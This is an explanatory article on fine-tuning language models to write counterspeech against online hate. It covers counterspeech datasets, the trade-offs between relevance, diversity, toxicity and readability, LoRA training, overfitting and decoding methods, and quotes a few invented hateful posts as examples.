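# Generating counterspeech with fine-tuned language models: trade-offs between relevance, diversity, toxicity and readability

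## What counterspeech is and what a model must do to write it

Counterspeech is a direct reply that challenges a hateful post without removing it. Volunteers, charities and ordinary social media users write it by hand. Computer scientists have also begun to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft these replies, often by training an existing model further on hateful posts paired with human answers. They then score the drafts on relevance (how closely each one fits the post), diversity (how much the drafts differ from one another), toxicity (how rude they are) and readability (how easy they are to read). A change that raises one score may lower another.

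American lawyers usually trace the idea behind counterspeech to a 1927 opinion by the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that where there is time for discussion, the remedy for falsehood is "more speech, not enforced silence". According to The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*, Brandeis still joined the rest of the Court in upholding the conviction of the defendant, a Californian woman who had helped found the Communist Labor Party of America.

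### Hate speech and the replies to it

In *Understanding hate speech*, the United Nations defines hate speech as any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another part of their identity. This is a working definition, as international human rights law has no universal one. It is broader than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence which that law prohibits, but it does not cover abuse of a government, a religious leader or a tenet of faith.

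This invented post is mild: "Immigrants are lazy. They only come here to live off the rest of us." It disparages a group but doesn't incite anyone to act, so a platform might well leave it up. Here are three ways to answer it.

| Kind of reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Factual | "Most immigrants of working age have a job, and they pay tax on their wages like everyone else." |
| Empathetic | "Money is tight for a lot of us, and that's frightening. The immigrant families on my street worry about the same bills." |
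| Denouncing | "Please don't post things like this. It's prejudice, and people here deserve more respect." |

Most classifications of such replies go back to work on Twitter by Susan Benesch of the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group, and her colleagues. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, list the eight strategies in that taxonomy:

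- presenting facts
- pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction
- warning of consequences
- affiliation, which means building a bond with the author or with the people under attack
- denouncing
- humour or sarcasm
- tone, for example empathetic or hostile
- images and other media

A single reply can use several of these strategies. The empathetic reply above combines affiliation with a gentle tone. Later researchers adjusted the list to suit their material. Some dropped images, and some added the counter-question ("Which immigrants do you mean?").

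In *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, Benesch, Ruths and colleagues recommend warnings, labelling a post as racist or hateful, empathy, humour and images. They advise against insults and against using fact-checking to persuade a post's author, though they allow that it may help onlookers.

Researchers disagree about whether counterspeech must respond to a particular post. The Dangerous Speech Project says it must, and uses "counternarrative" for material such as a feminist essay that opposes misogyny in general. Computer scientists often use the two words as synonyms, as Cosola, Paciello and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond automation*, a review of 45 studies.

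Definitions of counterspeech also disagree about civility. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) defines counterspeech as non-aggressive by nature, but most of the definitions that The Future of Free Speech collected don't require civility. An insulting reply can therefore count as counterspeech under these broader definitions, which make rudeness a matter of degree that someone has to measure. Researchers who give each generated reply a toxicity score are in effect using a broader definition.

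### Who writes counterspeech now, and why automate it

Much counterspeech is unpaid work. Some counterspeakers act alone, and others join large coordinated groups, such as those that use the hashtag #iamhere. Staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also write replies. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang et al., 2025) reports that NGO workers wrote or corrected many of the replies in the early training datasets, and that later projects have often reused that material without consulting the communities under attack.

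Ordinary users also respond to hate speech, but only occasionally. For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10 experienced counterspeakers and surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all of them American. Of those surveyed, 94% had seen hate speech online and 70% had responded at least once, if only with a downvote. While 22% saw hate speech frequently, only 8% responded frequently. Their most common tactic in written replies was correcting false claims, which, according to Benesch's guide, is unlikely to persuade the person who posted the hate speech.

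The most obvious argument for automation is that there are far more hateful posts than people willing to answer them. A good answer also takes time. One of the interviewees spent up to two hours looking for threads where a reply seemed worthwhile. In one study that Cosola and colleagues reviewed, experts needed about eight minutes to write a hateful post and its reply from scratch, but about one minute when they corrected a model's draft.

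The work also wears people down, because they have to read hate speech closely and repeatedly to answer it. Interviewees told Mun and colleagues that this sometimes became too much. People who reply can also become targets. In the survey, 31% of those who had seen hate speech said they had kept quiet because they did not want to anger people or receive hateful or threatening messages.

That fear varies between groups. Ping, Kumar and colleagues (*Behind the Counter*, 2024) had 458 Americans each reply to three hateful posts, then asked them about the experience. Women, younger people, more educated people and those who regularly witness online hate worried more about exposure and retaliation. Among participants who had never used AI writing tools, those who feared retaliation were more open to trying them.

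None of this shows that people want a machine to reply for them. In the survey by Mun and colleagues, the most common reason for staying silent, given by 73%, was that a reply would make no difference, and faster drafting doesn't change that. Participants also doubted that machine-written replies would be authentic. Experienced counterspeakers in particular wanted help finding posts and preparing answers, but wanted to keep control of what they said. The Future of Free Speech has designed its own application along these lines. The user uploads an offensive post, and the program drafts a response in the user's voice. On this view, the model only has to produce a draft that a person would be willing to post, ideally without editing.

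### From a language model to a counterspeech model

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. After "they pay tax on their", the word "wages" gets a high probability and "giraffes" almost none. To write a reply, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches a signal to stop. Researchers call the rule for picking words decoding.

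The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers. To set them, developers have the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjust the weights whenever it predicts badly. Most developers then train the model further to follow instructions.

A user can ask such a model for counterspeech with a prompt such as "Write a short, polite reply that challenges this post", followed by the post. The prompt can also include other information. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) gave their model up to two earlier messages from the same conversation in some tests, and ten earlier posts by the person who wrote the toxic message in others. Prompting does not change the model's weights. An untuned model is one that people use as released and steer only through prompts.

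Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on examples. For this task, each example is a hateful post and a reply to it, called a counterspeech pair. A post can have several good replies, so the invented post forms one pair with its factual reply and another with its denouncing reply. One pair in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* matches a post that blames Muslims for the slave trade with the reply that slavery is much older than Islam.

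During fine-tuning, the model takes a post as input and computes the probability of each successive word in the human reply. When that probability is low, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise it slightly. After training on hundreds or thousands of pairs of posts and replies, the model tends to answer new posts in the style of the replies it was trained on.

This procedure rewards a model for resembling the examples, so its output becomes more relevant, polite or plainly worded only if the human replies had those qualities. A model trained on a collection full of short denunciations will learn to write short denunciations, even if its designers wanted something else.

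Researchers can start from an untuned or a fine-tuned model, vary the training pairs, and put more or less context in the prompt. Each combination of these choices is a configuration, and Cima and colleagues compared 36 of them. Comparing configurations requires a standard for a good reply.

### Four qualities, and how they collide

People can judge replies one by one, but *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) points out that this does not scale and exposes human judges to the same hate speech that wears down counterspeakers. Researchers therefore rely heavily on qualities that a program can estimate.

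Relevance is how closely a reply addresses the post it answers. The factual reply above addresses the claim that immigrants don't work, while the denouncing one would fit under almost any hateful post. Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) find in *Deconstructing Stereotypes* that automatic systems often write generic replies that miss the stereotype behind the post. If a bystander half believes that immigrants are lazy, a reply that only says prejudice is wrong gives them no evidence to the contrary.

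Diversity is the extent to which the replies in a set from one configuration differ from each other. Cima and colleagues want it because different readers respond to different approaches, and because predictable replies seem less genuine. A user who finds the same sentence under ten posts will probably conclude that a bot wrote it.

Toxicity is a classifier program's estimate of how likely a text is to be rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Lower toxicity is better because, according to Benesch and colleagues, hostile replies can harden the original author's position, escalate the exchange and discourage others from joining in.

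Readability is how easy a text is to read. Programs usually estimate it from word and sentence length. Cosola and colleagues write in their review that readability matters because it affects how credible and clear a message seems and whether its audience understands it. Counterspeech has to work on people who are scrolling past, and few of them will stop to read a dense paragraph.

These four scores leave out a good deal, including truthfulness and persuasiveness, which Cima and colleagues also want replies to have. Replacing "most" with "all" in the factual reply would make it false but leave it just as polite and easy to read.

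The qualities also conflict. Suppose a model answers the invented post with "Calling immigrants 'lazy' makes no sense when so many of them work night shifts." This answer is specific because it identifies the insult and gives a reason to reject it. But it puts the insult beside the name of a group, and a classifier that reacts to that combination may rate it as more toxic than a vague appeal for respect.

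Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to counterspeech. The person posting uses "lazy" to disparage immigrants, whereas the person replying mentions it to object. Programs can have trouble telling the two apart, especially since people often leave out quotation marks in informal writing. Replies also commonly repeat the post's wording. Across 1,826 pairs of harmful posts and replies, the longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged between three and four words.

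Quotation doesn't always explain why counterspeech gets a high toxicity score, though. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports a check in which researchers deleted the quoted passages from real replies and replaced common slurs with the word "person". The measured toxicity hardly changed. People who answer hate are sometimes rude, and a model trained on their replies can learn the rudeness along with the arguments.

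Each added fact can similarly make a reply more informative but harder to read. A fuller answer to the claim about living off others, for example, might include employment rates, tax contributions and eligibility for benefits. A model that answered every post with "Let's be kind to each other" would be polite and easy to read, but its replies would all be identical and would not mention immigrants or work.

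## Choose the training data

A fine-tuned model imitates the replies in its training data, so the choice of dataset largely determines how it writes. In the datasets that researchers reuse most, hardly any of the replies appeared under a real hateful post. NGO staff, students or paid members of the public wrote or edited them to build the datasets, and many of the replies were first generated by a model.

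### Replies written by NGO staff

*CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for not copying replies from social media. An earlier collection of real Twitter exchanges quickly lost more than 60% of its pairs because the posts disappeared. Many of its replies came from ordinary users and contained offensive language. Publishing real replies by NGO staff would also have helped hostile users track the staff down.

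Three NGOs, in Britain, France and Italy, helped build the dataset, which covers only hatred against Muslims. In each country, two trainers wrote about 50 short texts typical of this hatred. People who already answered hate speech for the NGOs then met in groups of about 20 and typed up to five replies to each text. They could also write hateful texts of their own. The organisers wanted many varied replies more than a few perfect ones, so they asked participants not to overthink. Sessions lasted about three hours because a pilot had shown that people were too tired to continue after that.

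This produced 4,078 pairs in English, French and Italian, but far fewer hateful texts, with 136 in English and 50 in French, where each text has 34 replies on average. Three assistants later paraphrased every hateful text twice and translated the French and Italian pairs into English, which brought the total to more than 15,000 pairs. These additions contain no new arguments, and a model trained on the full set is shown the same reply three times, each time with a different wording of the same post.

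The NGOs' guidelines told writers to avoid abuse, use credible evidence and be careful with sarcasm. Facts account for 38% of the strategy labels on the English replies, denunciation for 19%, pointing out hypocrisy for 16% and questions for 12%. Affiliation, the friendly approach, accounts for 1%. One typical reply answers the claim that every Muslim is a potential terrorist by saying that every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker, doctor or philanthropist.

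### A model drafts, people correct

Writing everything by hand is slow, and CONAN covers only one group. For a broader dataset, Multi-target CONAN, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, let a model do most of the drafting. "Human-in-the-loop" means that people check the model's output and the researchers feed the corrected version back into its training. The procedure went like this:

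1. Twenty experts from two NGOs wrote a seed set of 880 pairs, which took about a month.
2. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on these pairs.
3. The model generated new pairs, inventing both the hateful post and the reply.
4. Three student interns, who had trained for two weeks, approved, edited or discarded each pair. They also checked any facts and noted which group the post attacked.
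5. When the interns had accepted about 500 pairs, the researchers added them to the training data and fine-tuned the model again from scratch.
6. The cycle began again with the new model.

Four rounds produced 3,000 pairs, and the work became easier. The interns discarded 63% of the drafts in the first round and 39% in the fourth, while the share they accepted unchanged rose from 1.5% to 10.9%.

The drafts also became more monotonous. A measure of repeated word sequences more than doubled over the four rounds, and by the end more than half of the new pairs concerned Muslims. The interns said that the drafts that needed no editing tended to be short and stereotyped, like "you cannot say this about an entire religion". Training a model on its own approved output makes it produce more of the kinds of drafts that reviewers find easiest to approve.

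The researchers then tried four ways to restore variety and collected 500 pairs with each. They gave the model hateful statements from another dataset, told it which group to write about, trained it first on arguments from the debating site Kialo, or combined all three. Repetition fell but stayed above its first-round level, and the drafts needed more editing than before.

In a side experiment, a model was trained only on the Kialo arguments, without any counterspeech. When it was given the statement that all Jews should be killed, it replied that there were alternatives, such as converting them to another religion. This is formally a counterargument, but the model had learned to dispute a proposal without learning the values that make a reply counterspeech.

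The finished dataset has 5,003 pairs. Muslims are the target in 27% of them, migrants in 19%, women in 13%, and LGBT+ people and Jews in about 12% each. People of colour, disabled people and other groups make up the rest. NGO experts wrote only the 880 seed pairs, although Fanton and colleagues call the dataset expert-based. The other four-fifths began as GPT-2 drafts that students approved or corrected.

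Both datasets stop after one reply, but people who post hate speech often answer back. *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DialoCONAN, a set of more than 3,000 invented conversations between a hateful user and an NGO worker. Two NGO workers with over ten years' experience wrote the first 222 conversations, each four, six or eight turns long. The conversations concern LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, Jews, people of colour and women.

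To produce the rest, the researchers tested 19 strategies of three kinds: joining pairs from Multi-target CONAN into longer conversations, paraphrasing existing conversations, and having language models write new ones. Three student interns edited the results. Joining pairs into a convincing dialogue was hard. When a program linked hateful messages that shared two keywords, the user often repeated the same message, and the interns deleted 21% of the turns. They deleted only 8% when the program matched each new hateful message to the reply before it.

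The instructions that accompany the data also depend on its format. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) instructs the model to provide a counter-narrative for the text when the data comes from the two CONAN sets of single replies. For DialoCONAN, it instructs the model to have a dialogue with the author and maintain the counter-narrative throughout.

Models that draft replies also invent facts. GPT-2 wrote in one draft that hate crimes had fallen, and the interns corrected it to say that those against queer people had almost doubled. To address this problem, the knowledge-grounded CONAN set of 2021 supplies background information for the replies to draw on. Dinkar and colleagues list its replies as machine-generated and evaluated by NGO workers. A later project reused its hateful posts but had people write the replies and correct machine translations. *Multilingual Hate Speech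 Detection and Counterspeech Generation* reports that this produced 2,384 sets of post, reply and background knowledge in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish.

### Replies written by paid members of the public

All the CONAN datasets are based on invented hateful posts. In 2019, Jing Qian and colleagues instead collected real ones from Reddit and from Gab, a social network with very little moderation. They paid crowd workers to write an intervention in each conversation. Their dataset is by far the largest of these collections, with about 41,600 pairs from Gab and 14,200 from Reddit. Its mix of targets reflects what users wrote rather than a list drawn up in advance.

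Crowd workers who write hundreds of replies for a small fee have an incentive to repeat themselves. Saha, Datta and colleagues (2024) tried to design the website for *CROWDCOUNTER* to prevent this. They took 1,325 abusive Gab posts from an existing dataset that covers ten communities, leaving out posts that were mostly slurs because a stock denunciation would answer any of them. Each post went to three workers, who each had to write a different one of six types of reply: warning, shaming, empathy, humour, contradiction or questions. The website rejected replies that had five words or fewer, contained grammatical errors, or closely resembled one that workers had already used more than ten times.

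This seems to have worked, since the 3,435 replies in CrowdCounter score 0.85 for diversity on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for the Gab data and 0.72 for the Reddit data. They are also longer, yet easier to read by two standard formulas. Their average toxicity is slightly higher, at 0.16 compared with 0.15 and 0.14.

Saha and colleagues deliberately left out factual replies as a type because Benesch and colleagues do not recommend them. Yet facts are the most common strategy in CONAN, a dataset of replies written by trained NGO staff. Choosing between these datasets therefore also means taking a side in the dispute over whether facts help.

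| Dataset | Hateful posts | Who wrote the replies | Size | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN | Invented, about Muslims | NGO staff and volunteers | 4,078 original pairs | 21 words in English and Italian, 14 in French |
| Multi-target CONAN | Invented, at least seven groups | NGO experts (880 pairs); GPT-2, with students editing | 5,003 pairs | Roughly 31 to 37 tokens (words or parts of words) for post and reply together, before editing |
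| DialoCONAN | Invented, six groups | Two NGO workers; programs and models, with students editing | Over 3,000 conversations | Four to eight turns in the seed conversations |
| Gab and Reddit interventions | Real | Crowd workers | About 41,600 and 14,200 pairs | 16 words |
| CrowdCounter | Real, from Gab, ten communities | Crowd workers | 3,435 pairs | 21 words |

### Human, translated and model-written replies

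Today's models write far better than GPT-2 did, so they could produce the training data themselves. *ParsCN* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) allows a comparison because its 1,100 Persian pairs come from three sources. Native speakers wrote 450 replies to Persian tweets. Another 150 pairs came from English, mostly from Multi-target CONAN, and were translated with Google Translate and edited by people. Four language models wrote the remaining 500, each with similar human-written pairs in its prompt as examples, and people reviewed and corrected these too.

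The table gives the average toxicity of each kind of reply and two measures of lexical diversity. The first measure is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and the second is the same ratio for two-word sequences. A higher ratio means more varied wording.

| Source of the replies | Toxicity | Different words | Different word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.061 | 0.384 | 0.879 |
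| Translated from English | 0.106 | 0.405 | 0.892 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.037 | 0.303 | 0.754 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.053 | 0.317 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.078 | 0.302 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4o | 0.088 | 0.410 | 0.873 |

Gemini's replies are the least toxic but among the most repetitive, while the translated replies are the most toxic and, measured by word pairs, the most varied. The native speakers' replies largely avoid this apparent trade-off between low toxicity and variety, as they are almost as varied as the translations with little more than half the toxicity. GPT-4o's replies are as varied as the native speakers' but more toxic.

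The sources answered different posts, which complicates the comparison. The translated pairs filled gaps in the material about gender and race, while the native speakers also replied to posts about politics, religion and the police. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity suggest that the translations' higher toxicity may come from the translation process or from the tone of the original. Sample size may matter too, because a larger collection repeats more words, and ParsCN has 450 replies by native speakers but only 125 by each model. That would disadvantage the human replies, so their lead over three of the models is probably real. All the toxicity averages are low, and the models are now one or two generations old.

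A team that can't afford human writers could still use model drafts, but it should check them for repetition as well as rudeness. Reviewers who read polite replies one at a time are unlikely to notice how similar they are.

### What a model picks up from each kind of data

Cima and colleagues fine-tuned models on three corpora with very different styles. Replies in the first, Multi-target CONAN, argue against a claim, usually without addressing the person who made it. In the same style, the factual reply to the invented post about lazy immigrants says that most immigrants work and pay tax. Training on such replies teaches a model to rebut claims but gives it few examples of asking someone to stop.

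The second corpus consisted of 2,974 toxic comments selected from the Reddit part of the intervention data, with human replies of limited length. The people writing these replies step into a conversation from outside, as a moderator would, and tend to be brief. The denouncing reply in the earlier example, which asks the author not to post such things, is closest to this style. A model trained on thousands of interventions this general is unlikely to learn to refer to the specific post it is answering.

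For the third dataset, which they always combined with Multi-target CONAN, they sampled ordinary comments and replies from five political forums on Reddit, including r/politics and r/the_donald. Nobody had selected these replies as counterspeech, and they may agree with the comment, joke about it or insult its author. They were included to make the model sound like a regular member of the forum. But regular members can be rude, and the training procedure does not separate their style from their rudeness.

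Cima and colleagues ran all three corpora through Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, to check how much rude text the models would be trained on. They counted the texts that scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training corpus | Share above the toxicity threshold |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Reddit comments and replies | 19.36% |
| Multi-target CONAN | 4.95% |
| Reddit intervention data | 1.46% |

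Nearly a fifth of the forum material is toxic by the same threshold they used to select toxic comments to answer. More surprisingly, the toxic share of Multi-target CONAN is over three times that of the crowd workers' interventions, even though its reviewers worked from NGO guidelines. The most likely explanation is the use–mention problem, since a rebuttal usually repeats the claim it answers, while a request to stop posting such things does not.

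It is unclear how much of Multi-target CONAN the models were trained on. Cima and colleagues say it has 500 pairs, as they did in an earlier paper, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024), but the counts by target group in the paper that introduced the dataset add up to 5,003. They may have dropped a zero, or used a single round of the original collection, since most rounds added 500 pairs, though their description names no subset. The 4.95% toxicity figure doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of texts out of either 500 or 5,003. They also give two sizes for the sample of ordinary Reddit replies, about 7,500 and about 5,000.

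If 500 pairs were enough to change how a model writes, then even a small dataset can make its writing worse if the pairs are chosen carelessly. A small set of carefully chosen pairs might be enough to repair the damage.

### Who has a say in the data

Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 computer-science studies of counterspeech and found that close to half took their hateful posts or replies from an existing dataset. Two-thirds of those used a dataset from the CONAN family. Asking specialists to write replies was the least common way to obtain them. In 26 of the studies, the people who labelled or judged the replies were the authors or other academics.

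In some papers, "expert" means an NGO worker who answers hate speech for a living, and in others it means a researcher in linguistics or computer science. Dinkar and colleagues found only six studies that had consulted the people concerned through a recognised form of participatory design, and four more that possibly had.

In discussions with researchers, participants from five NGOs that deal with online violence against women said that before drafting a reply, they would want to know when the post had appeared, how widely it had spread, how many followers its author had and whether the author knew the victim. Participants from two of the NGOs would use sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following, but would take a kinder tone with someone who had few followers and might still reconsider.

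None of the main datasets records these things, or whether a reply addresses the author, the victim or the onlookers. In about 43% of the studies, the researchers did not say which group the hateful posts attacked. A model can't learn to adjust its tone to the author's audience from pairs that contain only a post and a reply, even if the replies are good.

All five NGOs work on one kind of abuse, and the review did not test whether a model trained on data shaped by NGOs writes better counterspeech. NGO staff can also be hard to reach. In one of the studies, the researchers had no direct access to them, so they used crowd workers instead.

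Still, who writes the replies seems to matter, even when everyone follows the same guidelines. Chung and colleagues asked annotators whether they would definitely use a given CONAN reply themselves. They said yes to 47% of the replies written by someone of their own gender and 32% of the rest. The test involved only eight writers, so individual style may explain some of the gap.

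## Fine-tune the model and generate replies

After choosing the pairs, a team puts each one into a fixed format and splits them into three sets. It trains the model on the largest set, uses the second to decide when to stop training, and generates replies to the posts in the third. To generate each reply, a program uses the model's probabilities to choose words, and the rule it follows can make the same trained model's replies bland or erratic.

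### Format and split the pairs

A training example joins an instruction, a hateful post and the human reply in a fixed template. Cima and colleagues instruct their model to act as the moderator of a Reddit forum and answer a hateful comment briefly and respectfully. Farhan and Kaushik (2025), in *Hyderabadi Pearls at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, also include the group under attack, the language and some background knowledge in their template. They were competing in a 2025 shared task in which research teams used the same data to generate replies in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish. After training, the program fills in the same template but leaves the reply blank for the model to write.

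Most teams put about 80% of the pairs in the training set and 10% each in the validation and test sets. The test set shows how the model handles posts that were not in its training data. If a test post is a near copy of a training post, the model can score well by repeating a reply it has memorised.

Counterspeech data is prone to this problem because one post often has many replies and, in the expanded CONAN dataset, several wordings. For example, the training set might contain "Immigrants are lazy" and the test set "Migrants are bone idle", both paired with the same human reply.

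In *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (2022), Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues divided the 5,003 pairs of Multi-target CONAN into sets of 4,003, 500 and 500. They kept the same mix of target groups in each set and let no post appear in more than one. Paraphrases of a post can still end up in different sets, so it is safer to group all versions of a post, including translations, and assign each group to one set.

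Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026), in *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, merged four CONAN datasets and split the resulting 11,651 pairs purely at random. Some posts almost certainly ended up in both the training and test sets, which would have improved their fine-tuned models' test results.

### What the loss rewards

Training needs a number that says how wrong the model is. For a post x and a human reply made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ (words or parts of words), that number is the loss:

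L = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model assigns to the human writer's next token, given the post and the reply so far. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.05 adds 3.0. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it.

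The sum covers only the tokens of the reply, so that the model isn't trained to write the hateful post. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026), which is about generating structured data records, also uses the prompt as context and computes the loss only on the target text.

The loss is easier to interpret as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model that had a loss of 2.19 on pairs outside the training set, or a perplexity of 8.9. On average, its predictions of the next token were about as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely tokens.

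The formula has no term for relevance, diversity, toxicity or readability. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the human writers chose each word in each context. Suppose the training set pairs the invented post about lazy immigrants with the factual reply. A model that assigns a higher probability to the empathetic reply then gets a high loss, even if most readers would prefer that reply.

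*Contextualized Counterspeech* reports that the average toxicity of the model's replies rose from 0.050 to 0.119 after training on Multi-target CONAN. Nothing in the loss counteracted this increase. Penalising toxicity directly requires another kind of training, such as preference training or reinforcement learning.

### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every weight in a model with billions of weights takes a lot of memory because the training program has to store several extra numbers for each one. Most teams now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) used LoRA to train models to recognise hate speech, and each model took only three to seven hours on Nvidia A100 chips.

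A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the addition counts. B starts out filled with zeros, so at first BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the untuned one. Training then changes only A and B.

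A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a size that occurs in Llama 3 8B, holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, so the program trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as the full matrix holds.

Farhan and Kaushik used this rank for seven matrices in every layer of the model. This gives Llama 3 8B about 42 million trainable numbers, roughly half a percent of the total. They used QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen weights at lower precision, so that training fits on the kind of graphics card anyone can rent through Google Colab.

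LoRA limits how far the model can move from its starting point, but the loss stays the same.

### When to stop training

An epoch is one pass through the training set. With each further epoch, the loss on the training replies tends to fall, partly because the model memorises them. The loss on the validation set usually falls at first and then rises. This rise is a sign of overfitting, which means the model is getting better at the replies it has already seen but worse at answering new posts. An overfitted counterspeech model might answer a post about immigrants and housing with a memorised sentence about immigrants and jobs, which would be fluent and polite but irrelevant.

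The standard precaution is to check the validation loss at intervals and keep the version of the model with the lowest loss. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) capped training at four epochs and used the validation loss to decide whether to stop sooner. Tekiroğlu and colleagues tried two to five epochs and chose two for GPT-2. After two epochs, its loss was 1.32 on the training replies and 2.19 on unseen ones.

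Direct evidence from counterspeech is limited. Farhan and Kaushik report that Mistral 7B's overlap with the human replies, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 52.4 after 300 training steps to 43.5 after 500. Llama 3 8B's score barely changed, from 44.2 after 300 steps to 44.5 after 3,000. With 396 English training pairs, 3,000 steps are more than seven epochs even if each step used only one pair.

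These figures don't agree with the official results of the shared task, where the entry described as Mistral after 300 steps scored 45.2 and the one described as Llama after 300 steps scored 53.1. If someone swapped the labels, one of the two models still lost eight or nine points with longer training, but it is unclear which. If nobody swapped them, the scores of a single configuration can vary by about that much, and the apparent overfitting may be chance.

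The validation loss, like the training loss, measures only imitation, so the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is the one that best imitates the example replies. A team that cares about toxicity or diversity also needs to generate replies to the validation posts at several points during training and score them for those qualities.

### From probabilities to words

At each step of a reply, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The program converts the logits z into probabilities:

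pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets. The higher it is, the smaller the gap in probability between likely and unlikely tokens.

Suppose there were only three possible first words for a reply to the post about lazy immigrants. "Most" leads to "Most immigrants have a job", "Why" leads to "Why do you think that?", and "You" leads to an insult.

| First word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
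|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Why | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| You | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Halving the temperature cuts insults from about one reply in 11 to one in 63. It also makes the replies more alike. The chance that two replies open with the same word, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, rises from 51% to 77%.

Small risks add up over a whole reply. If each of 30 words has a 1% chance of sending the reply off topic or making it hostile, about a quarter of replies will have one of these problems. Lowering the temperature helps only when the words that cause them are unlikely. If the model has learned from the dataset that an insult is the most likely opening, a lower temperature will produce more insults.

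The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. It is equivalent to a temperature of almost zero, and it gives the same reply every time. It can also miss a more probable reply that starts with a less probable word. For example, suppose "Most" has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while "Why" has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "Most" and produces a sequence with a probability of 0.18, although the sequence starting with "Why" has a probability of 0.36.

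Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial replies at once, often five, and extending the ones with the highest total probability. The resulting counterspeech is not necessarily better, because a sentence that would suit almost any hateful post is a likely reply to each of them, and beam search tends to choose it.

The other common methods remove the least likely tokens, then draw one of the rest at random according to their probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the group is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability. In the example at T = 1, "Most" and "Why" together have a probability of 0.91. With p at 0.9, the program discards "You", and the insult can't occur. With p at 0.92, the program has to keep "You" as well to reach the threshold, so the insult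 can still occur.

### Five models and four decoding methods

Tekiroğlu and colleagues wanted to know which kind of model to fine-tune and how to decode from it. They compared five models:

- GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 built for conversation, which write from left to right and treat the post as the beginning of the text
- BART and T5, which first process the whole post with one component and then write the reply with another
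- BERT, which was built to fill in missing words and needed an added component to write at all

Tekiroğlu and colleagues paired each model with beam search (five beams), top-k sampling (k = 40), top-p sampling (p = 0.92), and top-k and top-p combined. Every pairing generated five replies to each of 500 test posts, 50,000 replies in all. The researchers compared the candidates with the human reply and kept the closest for evaluation. Two trained annotators then rated 200 sets of five replies, one from each model. Someone answering a new post has no human reply to compare with, so the published scores are probably better than a user would get.

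GPT-2 and DialoGPT performed best overall. Their replies were the least repetitive, with repetition rates of 7.7 and 8.2, compared with 20.7 for BART and 24.7 for BERT. The rate reflects how many word sequences recur across the replies. They also had the lowest toxicity, at 0.34, compared with 0.42 for BART and 0.41 for BERT. The annotators found BART's replies the most suitable but rather generic. They also repeatedly saw the line "they are our brothers and sisters", mostly from BERT, whichever group the post attacked.

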